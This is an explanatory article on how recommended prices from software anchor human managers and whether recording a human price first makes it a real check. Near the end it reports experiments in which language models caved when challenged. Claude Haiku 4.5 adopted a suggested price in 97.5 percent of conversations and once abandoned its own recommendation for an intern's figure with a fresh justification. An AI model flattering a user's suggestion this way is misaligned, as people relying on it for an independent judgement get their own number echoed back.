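Category managers saw the algorithm's price whether or not the researchers later blocked their override, so the experiments measure how much the overrides were worth but not how the displayed price influenced them. A manager might have wanted to discount a coat by 50 percent and settled on 35 after seeing the algorithm's 20. She might also have left alone a product she would otherwise have marked down. The experiments also lasted only about two weeks, so they can't show what the company eventually earned from clothes that remained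 unsold at the higher prices.

### Anchoring, inertia or saved effort?

The table gives the most likely reason for each behavior, along with other explanations that the data don't rule out.

| Behavior | Most likely reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel managers leave old prices in place for weeks | Saving effort | Anchoring on the old price |
| Hotel managers usually copy when they change a price | Saving effort | Agreement with the software or anchoring on it |
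| Hotel prices entered by hand move only 72 percent as far as the recommendation | Unclear | Discounting of exaggeration or anchoring on the old price |
| Zara's managers cut and merge prices against advice | Attachment to an old rule, which also saves later effort | Distrust of the forecasts |
| Franchise managers follow the software more when they have more prices to set | Saving effort | Belief that software handles complex problems better |
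| Zalando's managers leave most prices alone | Saving effort | Agreement with the software or anchoring on it |
| Zalando's managers propose one discount for all countries | Saving effort | Underestimating differences between countries |

Anchoring on the software's price isn't the most likely reason for any of these, but it may still have played a part. A manager who copies a price without forming her own has no estimate for the software to influence, so widespread copying can hide how strongly managers would anchor if they did make estimates. The best places to look for anchoring are the prices hotel managers typed in by hand and the overrides at Zalando, because in both cases people did some thinking of their own. But nobody recorded what those people would have chosen without seeing the software's price.

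Acceptance rates can't fill this gap, partly because they depend on what a firm counts. When a hotel's recommended price was more than 10 percent away from the current price, managers changed the price on only 11 to 14 percent of days, but when they did change it, they copied the recommendation 95 percent of the time. The acceptance rate for these recommendations is therefore 95 percent if the firm counts only price changes, but about 12 percent if it counts every day.

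At Zara, at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price as it was, so someone who never opened the software and left those prices alone would count as following it. At Zalando, the algorithm's price goes unchanged about 93 percent of the time, but an average product category contains about 39,000 products. Most of the unchanged prices probably got no individual review, so the figure is very weak evidence that managers agree with them.

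Even a well-defined acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the price a manager would choose before seeing the software's. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge this problem with their data, since they couldn't see what a manager would have set if the software hadn't persuaded her.

Some sales systems start from a human price. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer describe a field experiment at a company that sells aluminum to other businesses. They modeled each salesperson's past pricing, showed salespeople the price from their own model and let them adjust their original price. Profit increased, which the researchers attribute to more consistent pricing over time. A firm that records the original prices can see how much each salesperson changed them after seeing the model's price, which the hotels, Zara and Zalando could not do.

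A hotel could also test the effort explanation without asking managers for a first price. On a randomly chosen half of days, it could put a box for entering a price right next to the button that accepts the recommendation. If managers copied the recommendation much less often on those days, the extra screens caused much of the copying. If they entered their own prices but stayed very close to the recommended ones, saving clicks would not explain the closeness, and the hotel would have to find out whether managers agreed with the software or had anchored on its price.

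## Does asking for the human price first weaken the pull?

A human-first workflow produces two human prices, a first price and a final price, and the recommendation can affect them differently.

When a property manager records her price before seeing that day's recommendation, the recommendation can't influence her first price, but it can still influence her final one. Even the first price may reflect yesterday's price or what she has learned about how the software usually sets prices. Suppose she would charge $2,000 for an apartment on her own, and the software recommends $2,300. If she sees the recommendation first and moves 60 percent of the way toward it, she charges $2,180. She charges the same rent if she records $2,000 first and then moves 60 percent of the way, though the firm now has a record of her own opinion. Asking for her price first changes the final rent only if committing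 to $2,000 changes how far she moves afterwards.

The Iowa experiment shows that people can move a long way after committing, but it had no group that saw the software's price first. Several other experiments varied the order, but they used X-rays, criminal cases, meals and photographs of strangers instead of prices.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then revealed the output and could revise their diagnoses.

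The radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, while those who diagnosed first reported 65 percent. This difference is uncertain because there were so few participants, and it is statistically significant only by the lenient standard the researchers had chosen.

The findings near the AI's 60 percent cutoff provide better evidence. Probabilities of 59 and 61 percent are almost the same, but the AI flags only the finding with the higher one. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 20 percent of the findings just below the cutoff and 48 percent of those just above it, a rise of 28 percentage points. Those who diagnosed first reported 25 and 40 percent, a rise of 15 points.

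The radiologists who diagnosed first made nearly all their decisions before they saw any flags, so most of their 15-point increase probably came from what was visible in the X-rays. The flags may then explain only about 13 of the 28 points in the other group.

After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologists who had diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI. In 47 of these changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 11 percent of all findings, so these additions raised the share of flagged findings they reported from roughly 61 to 65 percent. In this experiment, diagnosing first weakened the pull on the final answer as well, because people seldom reopened a case they had finished.

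The screen preset every answer to "no", so agreeing with a flag took extra clicks in both groups. The wish to save effort therefore doesn't explain why the AI-first group agreed with more flags, but it could help explain why the other group left its diagnoses alone.

Agreeing with the AI less often didn't make the radiologists more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues scored their answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The AI-first group got 91 percent right and the other group 90 percent, while the AI alone got 94 percent. The researchers also separately scored findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, because the majority view is a more reliable standard for those. When the AI was right about these findings, the AI-first group got 96 percent right and the other group 94 percent. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group got 62 percent right and the other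 group 66 percent.

At face value, diagnosing first was 2 points worse when the AI was right and 4 points better when it was wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. These differences are small compared with their margins of error, but the same reasoning applies to prices. If the software is usually right, a workflow that makes managers resist it has far more chances to do harm than to help.

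The order seemed to matter most for less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, the AI-first group reported it 76 percent of the time and the other group 65 percent. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. The radiologists may have looked harder when the dog's life could be at risk. However, the researchers decided to compare critical and less serious findings only after seeing their results, so the difference needs a separate test.

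Radiologists who committed to a diagnosis and then found that the AI disagreed were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who saw the AI's output from the start, and they rated the AI as less useful. A firm that introduces human-first pricing to get disagreements reviewed may have to require the review, because managers might not ask for it.

### A good first answer can still go wrong

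The radiologists' final answers stayed close to their first ones, but other people's may not. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants read witness testimony and judged whether defendants were likely to be guilty. They also saw verdicts that the researchers had scripted and presented as an AI system's. One group gave its judgment first and then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict, while the other group did these steps in reverse order.

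In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, rating the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The AI's verdict fit the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, 66 percent of people who judged before seeing the verdict were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged afterwards. Seeing the verdict first helped when the AI was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63 percent judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged first.

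But the people who judged first didn't keep their advantage. Once they had seen the wrong verdict, only 43 percent still gave the right answer, compared with 34 percent of the AI-first group at the same step. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's mistake. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer and 10 with the AI's, so the other 32 must have chosen the middle option. Compromising was understandable, because the AI had been right both times before and nobody had told them how accurate it was. But it moved many of them away from a correct judgment. In the same way, a manager might correctly judge a rent to be $2,000, see a mistaken $2,300 and settle on $2,150.

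The second experiment had 260 participants and used nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI was wrong in three of them. Participants now rated guilt from 0 to 100, so the ratings show how far the AI moved their judgments. When the testimony pointed to innocence, the AI-first group's average rating was 17 if the AI agreed with the testimony and 28 if it didn't. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 81 and 71. The wrong verdicts therefore moved their judgments by 10 or 11 points. When the testimony pointed the same way, people who hadn't yet seen the verdict gave nearly the same ratings whether the AI was right or wrong, so the cases themselves probably don't explain the difference.

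When people then confirmed or modified the AI's verdict, the order again made little difference. Among those who had judged first, 31 percent got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the AI's verdict first. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the human should judge first and that a third party should resolve disagreements, since the person who made the first judgment may abandon it. For a pricing firm, this would mean that when a manager's first price differs widely from the software's, the case goes to a second manager before anyone sets the final price.

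### Is it the order or the extra thought?

Someone who sets a price before seeing the software's usually thinks more about the question, or at least considers it twice, so it is hard to tell whether she benefits from avoiding an anchor or from thinking harder.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied designs intended to make people think. 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75 percent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Each worker tried two designs, which could include working without the AI.

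When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to replace only 8 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately. The three slower designs raised this to 27 percent, but people without any AI managed 49 percent. Across all the questions, the slower designs did no better than immediate advice, with 57 percent right compared with 56 percent.

The 27 percent is an average for the three slower designs. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, so the result doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking a button. Agudo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for judging first in particular, which is a stronger claim than the published comparisons support.

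People rated the slower designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but no more difficult. With the slower designs, they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less eager to use the system often, though both differences could be due to chance. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a firm that asks managers which pricing screen they prefer may pick one that makes mistakes harder to catch.

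The benefits may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the slower designs helped participants find the ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed such work. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

An experiment by Green and Chen (2019) compared the two orders more clearly. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first and those who never saw it. Fogliato and colleagues call the improvement marginal. People who answered twice also considered the case twice, so some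 of the gain may have come from the second look rather than from avoiding an anchor.

### When seeing advice first pushes people away

So far, seeing the advice first has either drawn people toward it or made little difference. But in five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015, *Pushing away from representative advice*) found that people who saw typical advice before forming an opinion were less likely to give a final estimate close to it than people who estimated first and then revised.

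The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two experiments from this research. In one, 605 online participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a small bonus for coming within three years of the correct age. Half of them received advice before they saw the photograph. The other half guessed first, then received the advice and could revise their guess. The researchers told both groups that the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was typical of what people would guess without advice.

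People who saw the advice first tended to guess slightly above or below it and had less confidence in it. In another of the studies, people who saw advice first were more likely to judge it unfavorably and look for more clues.

This is likely because the two groups use the same number for different purposes. Someone who reads "40" before looking at the photograph treats it as a claim to test, and can find a reason in almost any face to go a little higher or lower. Someone who has already guessed 41 takes the advice as confirmation and may switch to 40, but someone who guessed 52 tends to doubt the advice and ignore it.

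The insufficient adjustment account of anchoring doesn't obviously predict the push-away effect, because a person who starts from a plausible number has no reason to leave it. But Rader and colleagues also found the effect when they used the standard anchoring procedure with median advice, so it doesn't come only from describing the number as advice.

The other experiment had 1,232 participants, some of whom received bad advice, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. Seeing bad advice first pulled people toward it and made them less accurate. Seeing good advice first also made them less accurate, because they moved away from it. Participants who guessed before seeing the advice were therefore more accurate overall, though both orders led to more accurate guesses than no advice.

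If managers treat recommended prices in the same way, seeing the software's price first would lead them to adjust good recommendations needlessly and stay too close to bad ones. In the New York experiments, people similarly followed the model too little on ordinary apartments and too much on an unusual one, though those experiments didn't randomly vary the order.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions in these experiments. For the meals, it refers only to questions on which the AI was wrong.

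| Task | Possible answers | Source of advice | Order that ended closer to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Yes or no | AI that was more accurate than the radiologists | AI first |
| Meals | One of about ten ingredients | Simulated AI, right 75% of the time | Immediate advice (against three slower designs together) |
| Criminal cases | High, medium or low | Supposed AI of unstated accuracy | No clear difference |
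| Ages, typical advice | A number | Supposedly another participant | Guess first |
| Ages, extreme advice | A number | Supposedly another participant | Advice first |

Part of the conflict arises because researchers measure anchoring by a group's average answer, but measure the push-away effect by how many people finish close to the advice. Suppose ten managers see a recommended rent of $2,000 before pricing an apartment. Five choose $1,940 and five choose $2,060. Ten others price it before seeing the recommendation, and afterward six of them choose $2,000, two choose $1,900 and two choose $2,100. Both groups average $2,000, although only the second includes anyone who matched the recommendation. If a higher recommendation raised both averages by the same amount, the groups would also have the same anchoring index. A recommendation can therefore anchor a group's prices even when nobody in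 the group chooses the recommended price.

The form of the answer also matters. A radiologist can only accept or reject a flag, but someone guessing an age can move two years away from the advice and feel she has contributed. A rent is a number, so small departures should be more likely. But an "accept" button like the one at the hotels makes pricing more like a yes-or-no question, which may hide any push-away effect.

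Confidence in the adviser is another plausible reason. People have little cause to defer to an anonymous survey participant, and Rader and colleagues found that lower confidence in the advice explained at least some of the push-away effect. A manager who trusts her pricing software should push away from it less. The radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI less useful, while the people who guessed ages first had more confidence in the advice, which seems to contradict this explanation. But a second opinion that matches the first can seem trustworthy without seeming useful, because it doesn't change the person's judgment.

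The last difference is how attached people are to their first answer. An online participant has little reason to defend a guess about a stranger's age, while a radiologist in that experiment, where the median experience was nine years, has just made a professional judgment and would have to reopen the case to revise it. Managers could also face a penalty for departing from a recorded first price, like the one McLaughlin and Spiess describe for departing from a recommendation. A manager whose name is on that price might resist a good recommendation because changing her mind would look like admitting an error.

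None of the experiments varied all of these conditions together, so they can't show which one matters most. A test with rents could randomly assign the order and the description of the adviser, and include some apartments for which the software's price is badly wrong. If Rader and colleagues' account applies to pricing, managers in the software-first group should end up further from good recommendations and closer to bad ones. If managers mainly become attached to their first prices, those in the human-first group should stay further from both kinds of recommendation.

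### Following the software less, or following it better

A manager can follow software about as often as she should and still follow it on the wrong apartments. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. (The group includes researchers from the Iowa house-price experiment.) Their method treats each decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. It divides the gap between her results and the best possible results into two parts:

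reliance loss = best possible score − best score at her actual rate of following the AI

discrimination loss = best score at her actual rate − her actual score

To compare different tasks, the researchers divide both by the most that ideal cooperation could improve on the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Suppose a manager and the software disagree about 100 apartments, and the software's price is better for 70 of them. A perfect judge would choose the better price every time and score 100. The manager follows the software 90 times. Even if those 90 include all 70 apartments where the software is better, she is wrong about the other 20, so her best possible score is 80 and her reliance loss is 20. If she picks the 90 at random, she gets about 63 right when she follows the software and 3 when she doesn't, for a score of 66. Her discrimination loss is the difference between 80 and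 66, which is 14.

Suppose a human-first workflow makes her follow the software only 70 times, which is the ideal rate, so her reliance loss disappears. If she still chooses at random when to follow it, she gets about 49 prices right by following the software and 9 by keeping her own, for a score of 58. Her prices are now worse than before. Following the software less often helps only if she can tell which recommendations to reject.

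Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

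The reanalysis found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Their scores were similar to the other group's, though closer to the best they could have achieved with the information they had. Guo and colleagues conclude that predicting first can improve reliance without necessarily helping people distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. The apartment example shows that a change in the rate of reliance can itself lower one loss while raising the other, so the reliance loss alone is a poor measure of whether a workflow is working.

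The method doesn't directly cover prices, because a manager who has $2,000 in mind and sees $2,300 can settle in between, at $2,150. Its main lesson still applies, though. To reject the right recommendations, a manager needs to know something about the apartment or the software's weaknesses, and asking for her price first doesn't give her that knowledge.

### Pathologists and the problem of the earlier estimate

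A study of pathologists comes closer to pricing because the experts gave numerical estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. All of them first estimated without help, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

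The researchers then modeled the experts' final estimates as a weighted combination of their earlier estimates and the AI's predictions. Without time pressure, the experts' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.41. With time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The researchers take this as evidence that the experts anchored on the AI, and did so more strongly when hurried.

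The study doesn't compare human-first with software-first work, because everyone estimated alone in the first round and saw the AI in the second. The researchers randomized whether people began each round with or without time pressure, but not whether the AI came first. Because the rounds were two weeks apart, the second was also closer to a software-first workflow than to one in which a manager records her own price and sees the recommendation moments later.

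The gap between rounds is also a problem because experts don't give exactly the same estimate every time. Even if they ignored the AI completely in the second round, their new estimates would resemble its predictions, because both depend on how many tumor cells are in the image. If the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images, and the AI and the experts in each round all make independent errors with a standard deviation of 15, the same calculation would give the earlier estimate and the AI weights of about 0.42 each, so the AI would seem to have had a large influence even though nobody had used it.

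This example is deliberately extreme. In practice, an expert who misreads an image once will often misread it the same way again, which would shift weight from the AI to her earlier estimate. The AI probably had some influence, since the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, though practice may also have helped. But the reported weights don't isolate that influence. The higher weight on the AI under time pressure also doesn't prove that hurried experts relied on it more. Their unaided estimates were less accurate when they had only 10 seconds, and the calculation would give less weight to less reliable earlier estimates even if the experts relied on the AI no more than before.

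Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 67 of 560 cases, the experts changed their estimate in the direction of the AI's advice and crossed a clinically important threshold of 25 percent tumor cells. In 38 of those cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake. Estimates were better on average with the AI, but slightly more of the changes across this threshold, where the estimate could affect treatment, were harmful than helpful. The study had no group that estimated twice without the AI, so it can't show how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

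A firm that compares a manager's prices from two different weeks faces the same difficulty. If she priced a room at €100 last Monday without the software and at €106 today after seeing a recommendation of €110, some of the €6 increase may reflect her own inconsistency. Recording her first price immediately before showing her the recommendation reduces this problem.

### From X-rays to rents and appraisals

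Two parts of this evidence should carry over well to pricing. Whatever the task, a recommendation can't directly influence the first price while it is hidden, and it can still change the final price once it is shown. The size of that change is much harder to predict from these studies, because the radiologists hardly changed their judgments, while the people judging defendants often compromised. A property manager resembles both groups in some ways. She is a professional with her own information, like the radiologists, but she can compromise on a price between her own and the recommended one, like the people judging defendants. She may also be able to change the same rent the next day.

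The consequences of disagreeing with a price also matter, as home appraisals show. When a buyer applies for a mortgage, the lender's appraiser often knows the agreed purchase price before valuing the house. Comparing her valuation with one by an appraiser who doesn't know that price is an imperfect test of anchoring on a software price, because the two kinds of price differ in two ways. The buyer who agreed to the contract price has probably seen the house and is willing to pay that amount, so the price can contain information that neither appraiser has. An appraisal below the contract price may also shrink the loan and end the sale, which gives the informed appraiser a reason to match the price even if she thinks it is too high.

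If appraisers who knew the contract price came closer to it than those who didn't, the difference would therefore combine anchoring, learning and pressure to let the sale go ahead. Hiding the contract price would remove all three. But if a recommended rent is hidden only until the manager has recorded her own, she can still learn from it, and may still feel pressure to follow it, when she sets the final rent.

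## When is a price given first a real check on the software?

A manager's first price works as a check if it tends to be far from the software's price when the software is wrong and close to it when the software is right. Recording her price before she sees the software's helps, but isn't enough. She also has to be accurate enough to notice the software's error, and she mustn't make the same error for reasons unrelated to seeing its price.

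### Catching a price that is 20 too high

Suppose an item is worth 100 and the software recommends 120. A manager who hasn't seen the recommendation prices the item at 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If her price and the software's differ by more than 15, the firm asks a second person to review the item.

If the firm uses her first price, the error triggers a review whenever that price is below 105. (A price above 135 would too, but she almost never goes that high.) If her errors follow a normal distribution, her price is below 105 about 69 percent of the time, because 105 is half a standard deviation above her average.

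If the firm has only her final price, it will almost never catch the error. Suppose she gives the software's price a weight of 0.7, so her final price is only 30 percent as far from it as her own opinion was. The final gap then exceeds 15 only if her own opinion is more than 50 below the software's price, which means under 70. That is three standard deviations below her average and happens about 0.1 percent of the time. She knows just as much about the item in both cases, but the firm doesn't find out that she disagreed.

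First prices also cause false alarms. When the software is right and recommends 100, her first price is more than 15 away about 13 percent of the time. If the software is 20 too high on 50 items out of 1,000 and right on the rest, the firm will review about 162 items and catch 35 of the 50 errors. Nearly four in five reviews will find nothing wrong with the software's price.

The manager's first price is a useful check only if she can estimate accurately without seeing the recommendation. If her standard deviation were 5, the first price would catch 84 percent of these errors with almost no false alarms. If it were 20, the first price would catch 64 percent but also flag 45 percent of the correct prices, which isn't much better than picking items at random.

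### Could a lower threshold do the same job?

One objection is that the firm can lower the threshold instead of asking for a first price. If the manager always gives the software a weight of 0.7, every gap shrinks to 30 percent of its original size. The firm can then cut the threshold from 15 to 4.5, and her final prices will trigger the same reviews as her first prices would have. It can also work out what her first price would have been. If the software's price is 120 and her final price is 114, the gap of 6 is 30 percent of 20, so her own price was 100.

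This works only if the weight is constant and the firm knows it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong hypothesize that people tend to average their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. That would be a bad way to set prices, but it would make a lower threshold more effective. Different people can still use different weights, though, and a firm can't measure those weights unless it records first prices.

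The table shows what happens in the example when weights differ. In the last two rows, the average weight is still 0.7.

| What the firm compares with the software's price | Threshold | Flagged when the software is 20 too high | Flagged when the software is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 15 | 69% | 13% |
| Final price, weight always 0.7 | 15 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| Final price, weight always 0.7 | 4.5 | 69% | 13% |
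| Final price, half the managers at 0.5 and half at 0.9 | 4.5 | 44% | 18% |
| Final price, 70% copy the software and 30% ignore it | 15 | 21% | 4% |

When half the managers give the software's price a weight of 0.5 and half give it 0.9, the lower threshold catches fewer errors than asking for the manager's price first and causes more false alarms. Nearly all of the flags come from the managers who follow the software less. The firm could give each manager her own threshold, but that wouldn't help if her weight also changes from one item to the next.

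When a manager copies the software's price, the gap between the two prices is zero whatever the manager would otherwise have said, so the firm can't catch an error whatever threshold it sets. If 70 percent of managers copy, the firm can catch at most 30 percent of the errors this way. Copying was common among the hotel managers and, to a lesser extent, in the Iowa house-price experiment.

The recommended price can also change what the manager looks at. If she sees a high price, she may admire the new kitchen and never check the basement. In the New York experiments, some people overlooked an apartment's odd layout until a warning drew their attention to it. If the manager never notices something, the firm can't recover that information from her final price.

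### How a first price stops being independent

A manager can repeat the software's error even if she hasn't seen today's recommendation. One reason is that the current rent on her screen came from the software if she accepted its last recommendation. Suppose the software has been 20 too high for weeks, and she moves halfway from her own opinion toward the 120 still on display. Her first prices will then average 110 with a standard deviation of 5, and the check will catch the error 16 percent of the time instead of 69 percent.

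But seeing the current price can also help. If yesterday's price of 100 was right and a data error pushes the recommendation to 120 overnight, a manager who moves halfway toward 100 catches the error 84 percent of the time. Seeing the current price therefore makes her better at catching sudden errors but worse at catching lasting ones. A firm that worries about lasting errors could hide the current price for some items.

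Competitors' prices can cause a similar problem. If the landlord across the street licenses the same software, a manager who looks up the rent there to check the market may be looking at another output of the same model, with the same error.

She may also have learned to price like the software, as people in the New York pilot seem to have done. If the software doesn't account for street noise, for example, a manager who has read its recommendations for years may stop lowering the rent for noisy apartments. A firm could test for this when the vendor updates the algorithm. Suppose the new version adds more to the rent for parking, although tenants' tastes haven't changed. If managers' first prices for apartments with parking gradually rise over the following months, the managers are probably learning from the software.

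Software can also learn errors from the manager. If she has always undervalued balconies, software trained on her past prices will undervalue them too. When both make the same error of 20, her first price is on average equal to the software's, and the check flags the software's price only 13 percent of the time, the same rate as when the software is right. So when a salesperson agrees with a model of her own past pricing, like the one in Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's aluminum experiment, the firm can conclude that she prices consistently, but not that her prices are right.

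Finally, a busy manager may type any number just to reveal the recommendation. If she types yesterday's price, the firm will get false alarms whenever the market moves. If she knows that a large gap means more work, she may instead guess what the software will recommend. That is worse, because her guesses will make the two prices agree, and the agreement will look like evidence that the software is right.

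A firm can check whether a manager's first prices add any information by comparing the gaps between her prices and the software's with what the items turn out to be worth. If her errors have a standard deviation of 10, the software's have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are independent, then items she prices 10 below the software should be worth about 2 less than the software's price on average. If they are worth no less, her first prices add nothing. The eventual rent or sale price is an imperfect measure of worth because the firm's own price influences it, as Zestimates may influence sale prices.

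This test also can't detect errors that the manager and the software share, because those never appear in the gap between their prices. To find them, the firm needs a sample of items priced by someone who has neither used the software nor trained with its users.

### Hiding the human price from the adviser

The two prices also stop being independent if the adviser sees the human's number first. Most research on this concerns human advisers. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who ask for a numerical estimate include their own thinking between 20 and 50 percent of the time. Their five preregistered studies, with 6,981 participants, suggest that people do this partly to make a good impression, and that they succeed. But those who reveal their number gain less from averaging it with the advice, because the two numbers share errors.

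Suppose a person and an adviser are equally accurate, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The error of their average has a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the adviser hears the person's number first and moves halfway toward it, this rises to about 7.9. If the adviser repeats the person's number, it is 10, so the advice does not improve accuracy.

A human-first workflow could make this mistake more common. In two more preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, reported in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to reveal their own view and so anchor the adviser. A manager who has just worked out a rent of $2,000 may ask a colleague, "I'm thinking $2,000. What do you think?"

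The adviser can also be a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, a consultancy paper by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, tests how a suggested price affects the prices these models recommend. Both researchers list McGill University as their affiliation, but Charles River Associates (CRA), an economic consultancy, hosts the paper, and CRA's announcement under the same title (2026) refers to "CRA's Maxime Cohen". A company that sells advice could benefit from evidence that chatbots are unreliable advisers. The researchers say they have made their data, prompts and code public, so others can check the results.

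In one experiment, two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, recommended a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The instructions gave the shirt's unit cost of $12, the target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. Over 1,000 runs per model with no suggested price, Claude's recommendations averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97. In other runs, the instructions also included a price suggested by a source such as an intern, a manager or the consultancy McKinsey.

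A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's price by $6.41 on average, and a suggestion of $52 lowered it by $5.38, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.45. GPT's index was about 0.69, based on suggestions of $47 and $70. Both models gave less weight to absurd suggestions. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average by less than a dollar and GPT's by $5.55.

A suggestion from a manager or a consultancy may contain real information, so these numbers alone don't show a bias. The models' behavior after they had already recommended a price is harder to defend. The researchers challenged them once, asking, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then mentioning the suggestion. Claude then chose exactly $78 in 97.5 percent of conversations, compared with 15 percent when the suggestion came before its first answer. GPT chose exactly $70 in 32 percent of conversations, compared with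 7 percent. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48, but when told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and gave a new justification.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the difference to timing, but their two designs also differ in wording. The early suggestion was a neutral note, while the late one questioned the model's answer, so the models may have responded to the doubt as much as to the order. Either way, if a manager asks a chatbot for a price, objects that she had a different one in mind and then gets her own number back, her price hasn't been independently checked.

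Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found a similar weakness in simulated bargaining over 161 second-hand items, with one model as seller and another as buyer. When they told the seller to open with a high price, the agreed price rose by 26 to 44 percent of the distance between the buyer's and seller's target prices, depending on the model. Warning the buyer about the tactic removed at most about half of this effect. A seller who opens high may also be bargaining harder, so anchoring isn't the only possible explanation.

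Takenami and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length before answering were less susceptible. The two models in the T-shirt experiment were small versions of their makers' products, so larger models may be less affected by suggestions. A firm doesn't need to rely on that, because it can record the software's price and the human's price before either receives the other's, then have a separate program compare them.

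### Average, escalate or let a rule choose?

A firm with two independent prices still has to decide how to use them. Suppose the software is exactly right on nine items out of ten and 20 too high on the tenth, while the manager's errors still have a standard deviation of 10. The table compares four policies. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily.

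| Policy | Typical error | Items reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the software's price | 6.3 | None |
| Average the two prices equally | 5.9 | None |
| Use the best fixed weight on the software (0.71) | 5.3 | None |
| Review gaps above 15, otherwise use the software's price | 3.5 | 19% |

Averaging reduces the damage from the software's errors but adds some of the manager's errors to prices that were already right. The firm also doesn't find out that anything is wrong. If the manager sets a price of 100 and the software, using faulty data, sets 120, the firm charges 110, and the faulty data will affect the next item too.

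Reviewing large gaps does best in this example, but only because the reviewer in the table always finds the true price. If the reviewer's own errors have a standard deviation of 5, the typical error rises to 4.1. If the reviewer is no more accurate than the manager and simply replaces the software's price, the typical error is 5.6, slightly worse than the weighted average. Escalation therefore makes sense only if the reviewer has better information or more time than the manager had. The reviewer should also form an opinion before seeing the two prices, because otherwise they will become anchors.

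The software could instead suggest several options and let the manager choose. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyzes this mathematically. In its model, an algorithm ranks some items and shows the top few to a person, who picks one. The algorithm's ranking and the person's own ranking both contain random errors. The goal is to pick the best item, and for a pricing tool the items could be candidate prices.

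Suppose an algorithm shortlists two of three candidate prices, a manager chooses between them, and the two are equally accurate. At one level of accuracy the researchers discuss, each ranks all three prices correctly a little under half the time. Their formulas imply that either alone would pick the best price about 67 percent of the time. If the manager ranks the prices independently, the pair picks the best one about 69 percent of the time. The pair does better than either alone because the manager sometimes corrects the algorithm's first choice, and the algorithm sometimes removes a price she would have wrongly preferred.

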